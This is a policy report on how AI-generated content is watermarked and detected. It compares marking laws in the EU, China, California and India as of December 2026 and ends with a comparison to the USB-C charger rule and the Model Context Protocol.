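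Puccetti lists nine widely used or notable language models. By October 2025, developers had released the weights of six of them, including models from Mistral and DeepSeek. Some open models performed about as well as closed ones. For open models, he suggests structural marking, which builds the mark into the model itself so that it does not depend on a separate program. But people can train an open model further to change its behaviour, and the developer cannot guarantee that the mark will survive.

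Marking is therefore most useful when nobody is trying to hide where the content came from. If a newspaper receives a picture that someone made in Gemini as a joke and others passed on as real, a watermark could identify it as AI-generated in seconds. Someone planning a serious deception is more likely to choose a system that adds no mark, and better watermarks in Gemini or ChatGPT would not affect that system's output.

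### How far companies share detectors

A detector finds only the marks it was built to find. If OpenAI's detector finds no mark, a person or another company's system may have made the picture, or OpenAI's mark may have been lost. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that until October 2026, people checking a picture for SynthID watermarks had to try different companies' tools, because Gemini detected only Google's watermarks and OpenAI's website detected only OpenAI's.

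That month Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public, according to *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). The detector recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, the chip company Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Google said support for Apple would follow soon. Google warns on the site that the detector "is not a general AI detector".

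The table shows some of the main checking tools in late 2026.

| Tool | What it checks | Whose marks it finds | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Images, video, audio | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
| OpenAI's verification site | Images, audio, PDFs | OpenAI | Anyone |
| OpenAI's text detector | Text | OpenAI | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
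| Claude Content Checker | Metadata in files | Anthropic | Anyone |
| Claude text detector | Text | Anthropic | Eligible organisations, such as regulators and news media, and some businesses |

Google limits how many files each person can check on its site per day and bans automated bulk checking. A journalist can check a suspicious video there, but a social network could not use the site to screen every upload.

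Companies have begun to agree on common technology for marking images and audio. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the C2PA format, and OpenAI adopted a competitor's watermark in May 2026. The EU's marking duty didn't take effect until August, but it was already on its way, so it is hard to say how much of this agreement was voluntary. There is less doubt about text, because both companies say they introduced text watermarks to comply with EU law.

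Sharing a text watermarking method is not enough to make one company's detector work on another's output. Google and Anthropic both use forms of SynthID-Text, but with different keys, so a detector for Gemini's text will find nothing in Claude's. Each company has reason to keep its key secret, because anyone with the key could forge the watermark. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let other companies use the method but would not by itself let anyone check text from ChatGPT.

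Puccetti concludes that no technique will work across companies unless they agree on how to check one another's marks. He proposes a central verifier run by a trusted authority. A user would submit a text to the verifier, which would look for signed metadata and, if it found none, send the text to each participating company's detector. The companies could keep their keys and wouldn't have to use the same watermark. He also describes a looser version, in which several trusted organisations would offer the same service and companies would have fewer standards to meet.

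Under either version, false alarms from many detectors would add up. If ten companies' detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and their mistakes were unrelated, nearly 10% of human texts would be flagged by at least one detector. To bring the total back to 1%, each company would have to cut its rate to about 0.1%, and its detector would then miss more short AI-generated passages, which are already the hardest to detect.

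## Laws that require AI-generated content to be marked, 2023 to 2026

China, the EU, California and India all require companies to mark AI-generated content, but their laws differ in how closely they specify the method. China started in January 2023 with rules for "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter text, images, voices and video. The rules required a mark but didn't specify its format. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and California passed its AI Transparency Act that September. China prescribed a format in 2025, and India added marking requirements to its internet rules in February 2026.

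### Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act deals mainly with the risk of deception. Its second paragraph applies to providers, the companies that put generative AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. Providers must ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" within the limits of what is technically possible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

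Article 50(2) is a performance requirement, since it names no watermark or metadata format, but it is vague because it sets no error rate and no test. By contrast, a rule that a door must hold back fire for thirty minutes comes with a test that a laboratory can run. OpenAI's detector misses most text watermarks once someone has changed a quarter of the words. If a regulator objected that the mark is not robust, OpenAI could argue that nobody can yet do much better, and the article contains no figure that would settle the dispute.

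The four qualities can also conflict. A public watermark detector makes the mark more useful, but it lets people who want to remove the mark test their edits until one works.

According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, providers need not mark the results of standard editing, such as spellchecking and minor polishing. The final guidelines added translation to this exemption, but summaries and substantial rewrites still need a mark. Anthropic's watermark covers Claude's translations even though the guidelines exempt them. Providers may also omit marks in closed business systems that have safeguards against misuse. Open-source systems get no exemption, and cost alone does not excuse a provider from the duty.

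Article 50 also requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work, to visibly label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. A newspaper that publishes an AI-generated picture of a real politician may have to label it, even if the picture already contains a hidden watermark.

### What the code of practice expects

The AI Act requires the Commission to encourage codes of practice that put these duties into technical terms. Six independent experts led the drafting of the code on marking from September 2025, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The Commission announced the final text on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duty began (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

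The final text, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), requires most images, audio and video to carry two marks: digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The same applies to text inside a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF. The drafters' reason is that no single technique yet has all four qualities that Article 50(2) demands.

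Text in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough there. Very short texts are exempt, but a signatory must watermark any free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, even though the mark may be unreliable at that length. Companies may also keep fingerprints or logs of their output, but not as a substitute for marking it.

When someone uploads a marked picture for editing, signatories must try to preserve its existing metadata. They may not offer tools for stripping marks, and their terms of use must forbid customers from deliberately removing metadata. Open-source developers need only warn against doing so in their documentation.

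Each signatory must also provide a free detector for its own marks. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must always have free access with no limit on volume. Google, which signed the code, caps the number of files each person can check per day on its public site, so it will need to give these groups another way to check files.

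For text watermarks, the code lets companies restrict the detector to verified experts until the technology improves. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this. A company that replaces a detector must make sure the new one still recognises the old marks. This makes watermarks harder to change, since the company has to support every version it has used, but a picture from 2026 should remain identifiable as AI-generated years later.

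The code is closer to a design mandate than Article 50(2) is, because it names two kinds of technique, though not a particular watermark or metadata format. For metadata it refers only to "relevant established standards". IPTC (2026), a technical standards body for the news industry, takes similar wording elsewhere in the code to mean the C2PA format and a companion format called CAWG. OpenAI and Anthropic already use C2PA, so the code will probably strengthen C2PA's position.

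A signatory may use another technique, or only one, instead of the two required marks if it can prove to the authorities that this works at least as well. The proof should rest on recognised tests, but until these exist, a signatory may rely on its own documented testing, which the authorities can review. The code lists the kinds of damage that marks should survive, including screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, and printing and rescanning, but it sets no passing threshold for any of them.

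### Joining up the detectors by February 2027

The code treats interoperability as unfinished work, because common standards exist for signed metadata but not for watermarks. By 2 February 2027, each signatory must connect its watermark detector to the others' in at least one of these ways:

- a standard method of sending queries, so that one website or app can pass a file to the right detectors and understand their answers;
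- a "signpost" in the content, which anyone can read and which shows which detector to use;
- a detector that several companies run together and any other signatory can join;
- another arrangement that works about as well.

A signpost would reduce false alarms because software would query one detector instead of many. If a newspaper checks photographs with fifty companies' detectors, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine photographs, about 5% of genuine photographs will set off at least one detector. With a signpost, the rate would stay near 0.1%.

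A public signpost to the right detector is also easier to find and remove than a secret watermark. If someone removes it, the newspaper has to go back to trying many detectors. Someone could also copy the signpost onto a genuine photograph, but the detector it points to should then find no watermark, so the photograph should not be flagged as AI-generated.

Google's public detector, which also recognises some other companies' marks, resembles the shared detector on the list. To qualify, it would have to be open to other signatories, including small ones. Because companies can choose different options, there may be several partly connected systems in February 2027 before there is one place to check everything.

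### How binding the code is

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey Article 50(2) either way. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in July 2026. The Commission says signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show that their own measures are adequate.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of questions and answers, states that the code adds no obligations to those in the Act. But Article 50(2) does not mention the code's free detectors, 200-token threshold or February 2027 deadline, so the claim makes sense only if these are ways to comply with the article and other ways are also lawful. A company that has not signed the code could therefore offer one very strong watermark and argue that it is enough. According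 to Faegre Drinker, however, the Commission has indicated that authorities are likely to examine such companies more closely, with more frequent requests for information and for detailed comparisons with the code. Most companies will therefore probably find it easier to follow the code.

Signing a code of practice still gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes clear that codes of practice do not carry a presumption of conformity. Authorities can investigate a signatory and find its marks inadequate.

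By the end of July 2026 about 190 organisations had signed. The list that the European Commission (2026) keeps up to date has since grown to 95 signatories for the section on providers and 192 for the section on deployers, with some organisations in both. The provider signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image company Black Forest Labs. xAI, Midjourney and DeepSeek are not on the provider list, although all three must comply with Article 50(2) if they offer generative systems in the EU.

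If the Commission finds a code inadequate, the AI Act also lets it set common rules through an implementing act. It could use this power to require a particular technique. A committee of member states' representatives votes on such an act, and Parliament cannot veto it, whereas Parliament can block the delegated acts that update the charger law. The Commission has no grounds to use this power while it considers the code adequate, but it plans to review the code at least every two years.

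### What applies in December 2026

The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed large parts of the AI Act but gave companies only a short extension for marking. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Newer ones had to comply from the start.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people when they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
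| Visible labels on deepfakes and some public-interest text | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems launched since 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, for older systems | 2 December 2026 |
| Connected watermark detectors, for signatories of the code | 2 February 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

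Providers do not have to go back and mark content that their systems generated before 2 August 2026.

The European Commission finished its guidelines late. It approved their content on 20 July, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) specified that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. When the duty began on 2 August, companies could read the final English text but could not yet rely on it as adopted. By early November, the page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

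Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Smaller companies face the lower of the two limits. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the others. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems and impose daily penalties until it complies.

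As of 5 December 2026, the marking duty had applied to providers of older systems for only three days, too short a time for an investigation. The first decisions will show what "robust" and "reliable" mean in practice.

### China's compulsory metadata field

China's rules come closest to a design mandate. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content. A compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies what the labels look like and how software should write them. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

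AI services must add a visible label to content that could confuse or mislead the public. In a picture, the label's text must be at least 5% of the length of the shorter side, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels needs letters at least 50 pixels high. A video needs a label near the start that stays on screen for at least two seconds. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

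Services must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The standard names the field "AIGC" and lists what goes in it: whether the content is AI-generated, a code for the company that made it and a reference number for the item. The field also has space for the platform that distributes the content. The measures encourage but do not require services to add watermarks.

Platforms must read this field when someone uploads a file. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform must tell its users. If there is no metadata but the uploader declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform finds other signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

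Any platform can read a fixed field immediately, without a secret key or help from the company that made the content. But a screenshot removes the field, and someone could write a false entry because the standard makes security codes in the field optional. The measures therefore depend partly on a ban on removing, altering or forging labels. Users can ask for a file without a visible label, but the service must then explain their labelling duties and keep records for at least six months.

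The measures contain no fines and leave penalties to other Chinese laws. In April 2025, months before the measures took effect, the Cyberspace Administration made missing labels a target of a campaign against AI misuse. It has since announced action against apps and accounts that left labels out.

### California's list of required information

California's AI Transparency Act specifies what information the mark must contain but not which technique providers must use. It applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users or visitors and are publicly accessible in the state. It covers images, video and audio but not text.

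The hidden mark must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as this is technically feasible and reasonable. It must be detectable by the provider's own free public tool and consistent with widely accepted industry standards. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is feasible. Signed metadata can hold all this information but is easy to remove. A watermark is harder to remove and could carry a short code that the provider's tool looks up in a database. Companies will probably use both, as the EU's code expects.

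Providers must also let users add a visible label. If a provider licenses its system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the marking in place. A provider that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a breach lasting 30 days would cost $150,000. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can bring cases. For the largest AI companies, these penalties are a much smaller threat than the EU's fines.

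An amendment in October 2025 moved the law's start from January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's marking duty began. It also extended the law to companies that do not generate the content. From January 2027, online platforms with more than two million monthly users must check for provenance data in a recognised format and show users any they find. They must not knowingly strip this data from uploaded files. Websites that host AI systems for download must not knowingly offer systems that do not add the required marks. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must offer buyers a way to attach provenance data to the pictures they take.

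The EU's code merely encourages platforms to preserve metadata. California's approach deals more directly with the loss of metadata when people upload files.

### India's retreat from a fixed label

India moved away from a design mandate while writing its rules. In October 2025 the government proposed that a visible label cover at least 10% of an AI-generated image and that an audio label take up the first 10% of a clip. After a public consultation, it dropped these figures and required a prominent label instead.

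The final rules took effect on 20 February 2026, ten days after the government published them. They apply to audio, images and video that look or sound real, but not to text or routine editing. Online services that offer tools for making such content must label it and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance mark, including a unique identifier. The rules don't specify a format for the mark. Large social networks must ask users whether the content they upload is AI-generated, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the content if it is AI-generated.

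A service that breaks the rules can lose its legal immunity for what users post. Its legal risk would then depend on the content. Failing to label a harmless cartoon would carry little risk, but a platform that spread a fake video of a businessman confessing to fraud could be sued as if it had published the video itself.

### The four laws compared

The table runs from the most open technical requirement to the most specific.

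| Law | Who must act | Hidden mark | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI | Any machine-readable mark with the four qualities | August 2026, or December 2026 for older systems | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| India | Services with AI tools; large social networks must check uploads | Permanent metadata or another provenance mark, with an identifier | February 2026 | Loss of immunity for users' content |
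| California | Large providers; platforms and AI hosting sites from 2027, camera makers from 2028 | Any lasting mark with the listed information | August 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |
| China | AI services and platforms | The AIGC metadata field | September 2025 | Set by other laws |

A company that sells the same image generator in all four places can meet the first three laws with one combination of signed metadata and a watermark, as long as the combination includes the information California lists. For China, it must add another metadata field and, in many cases, a visible label of the prescribed size. This takes little extra work, because one file can hold several metadata fields.

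### The argument over naming one technique

The main argument for a common technique is that a shared detector works only if companies mark their content in the same way. If every company used the same openly published format, a web browser or a social network could check each picture on its own computers, without sending private photographs to an AI company, and the check would still work if that company closed. A common format would also help small developers, who could add a ready-made mark instead of designing one. Bontcheva and colleagues accept part of this argument in the code, where signatories recognise that open standards make marking cheaper and marking systems easier to connect.

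The 2025 paper *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* argues that companies can adopt watermarks as a symbolic gesture, since outsiders cannot test them properly. It calls for technical standards, independent audits and enforcement. This argument supports common tests at least as much as a common watermark. A law could let companies choose their own watermarks but require each one to survive the same crops, filters and rewrites.

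The strongest objection to requiring a particular watermark is that the methods are changing quickly. A law passed in 2023 might have required the best-known text watermark of the time, which was based on lists of favoured words. A year later Google published SynthID-Text, which is less likely to affect a system's writing. Companies would have had to keep using the older method until legislators approved the newer one. OpenAI, which has built its own text watermark, still regards the technology as immature.

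Naming one watermark in law would also mean that anyone who found a reliable way to remove it could remove every company's mark. When companies use different watermarks, an attacker has to defeat each of them. However, some methods, such as having another AI model rewrite a text, work against many text watermarks.

Another difficulty is that a common watermark would rely on a secret key, whereas a law can safely require a public format for signed metadata. Anyone who obtained the key might be able to put the watermark on genuine content. A politician's staff could then add it to an authentic recording of a bribe and dismiss the recording as fake. Giving each company its own key would limit the damage but bring back the need for separate detectors.

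These objections are much stronger for watermarks than for metadata. A law that named the C2PA format would mostly confirm a choice large companies have already made, and it would not stop them from adding other marks. Naming a text watermark in 2026 would mean choosing among methods that all work poorly on short or edited passages. Legislators can also standardise how detectors receive queries and return results without choosing a watermark, as the code tries to do by February 2027.

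In *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), a Future of Life Institute newsletter, experts reject some critics' claim that watermarking makes AI writing worse. Google's trial with Gemini users supports the experts, but only for Google's own watermark. The concern would be more serious if a law required a high detection rate for short texts, because a company could reach that rate only by influencing word choice more strongly.

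WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, sees the larger problem as who has to add the mark. Its response to the second draft of the EU code objected that people running disinformation campaigns would face "zero friction" because they could use models that don't add marks. It proposed that developers build marking into a model during training, that anyone who adapts the model preserve the marking where feasible, and that websites hosting models ensure they include it.

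The final code only encourages developers to build watermarks into their models. California's rule for hosting sites is closer to what WITNESS wanted, though it depends on the site's operator knowing that a system lacks marks. Neither can stop someone who downloads a model from training the watermark out of it. But many people use models without modifying them, so default watermarks would still reach content that currently has none.

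WITNESS also wanted signatories to report publicly on their marking in return for the legal benefits of signing. The final code requires them to document their compliance and give the documents to authorities on request. Journalists and researchers can test the free detectors, but without the companies' own results they will find it hard to compare watermarks.

### The slow arrival of European standards

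Under the EU's usual method, CEN and Cenelec would turn Article 50(2) into a harmonised standard with tests and thresholds for passing them. The AI Act does not fully provide for this, because it gives a presumption of conformity to companies that follow harmonised standards for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but not for marking. Regulators could still use a European watermarking standard to judge the state of the art, which they must consider under Article 50(2).

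The standards bodies CEN and Cenelec are already late with their standards for high-risk AI systems. They released the first, on quality management, for public comment in October 2025, less than a year before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The EU gave the delay as one of its main reasons for postponing those rules to 2027 and 2028.

It did not postpone the marking duty for the same reason, although watermarking standards are no further along. Bontcheva and colleagues write that both the watermarks and the interfaces between detectors still need standards. For now, the code takes the place of those standards. Its drafters finished in about nine months, while European standards take six years on average. They were faster partly because they left out the numbers that a standard would contain.

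### Published comparisons with the charger rule

Few people seem to have compared these laws with the charger rule in print. Rodrigues (2026) mentions them together in *Labelling AI, USB-C chargers and clocking off*, an article for Best for Britain, a group that campaigns for closer ties with the EU. Rodrigues presents AI labelling and the common charger as two of three EU decisions that can make people's lives easier, and argues that Britain must "restore our seat at the table" to influence such decisions.

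The EU's charger and AI-marking laws both affect products used in Britain, which had no vote on either. British buyers got USB-C iPhones, and Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because of an EU requirement. But OpenAI turns on its text watermark by default only in the EU, so the effect is not automatic. Software companies can vary a product by country much more cheaply than phone makers can.

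### The "USB-C port" that no law required

People in the AI industry more often mention USB-C when describing the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI systems to other software. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and the MCP documentation compares the protocol to a USB-C port for AI applications.

An AI assistant that can read a calendar, search a company's files and update a customer database needs a connection to each. Without a common protocol, developers have to write a separate connector for each pairing of assistant and tool, so ten assistants and a hundred tools would need 1,000 connectors. With MCP, each assistant and each tool needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 110 implementations. Each tool comes with a description of what it can do and what information it needs, and the assistant sends its requests in a standard form.

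OpenAI adopted MCP, a protocol from its competitor Anthropic, in March 2025, and Google announced support the following month. In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, which manages many open-source projects. By the protocol's first anniversary, its developers had revised it three times, and one revision replaced the method of sending messages over the internet. An assistant and a tool agree on a version when they connect, so developers don't all have to update on the same day.

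MCP spread without a mandate because the companies that adopted it benefited directly. An assistant that supports it can use thousands of existing tools, and a toolmaker reaches the users of many assistants. The companies also gave up little, since Anthropic made the protocol free to use.

A company that marks its output pays for the watermark and the detector, but most of the benefit goes to newspapers, schools and people who might otherwise be deceived. Some customers would prefer text that nobody can trace to an AI system, and the company could lose them to a competitor that does not mark its output. These incentives may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic introduced text watermarks only to comply with EU law.
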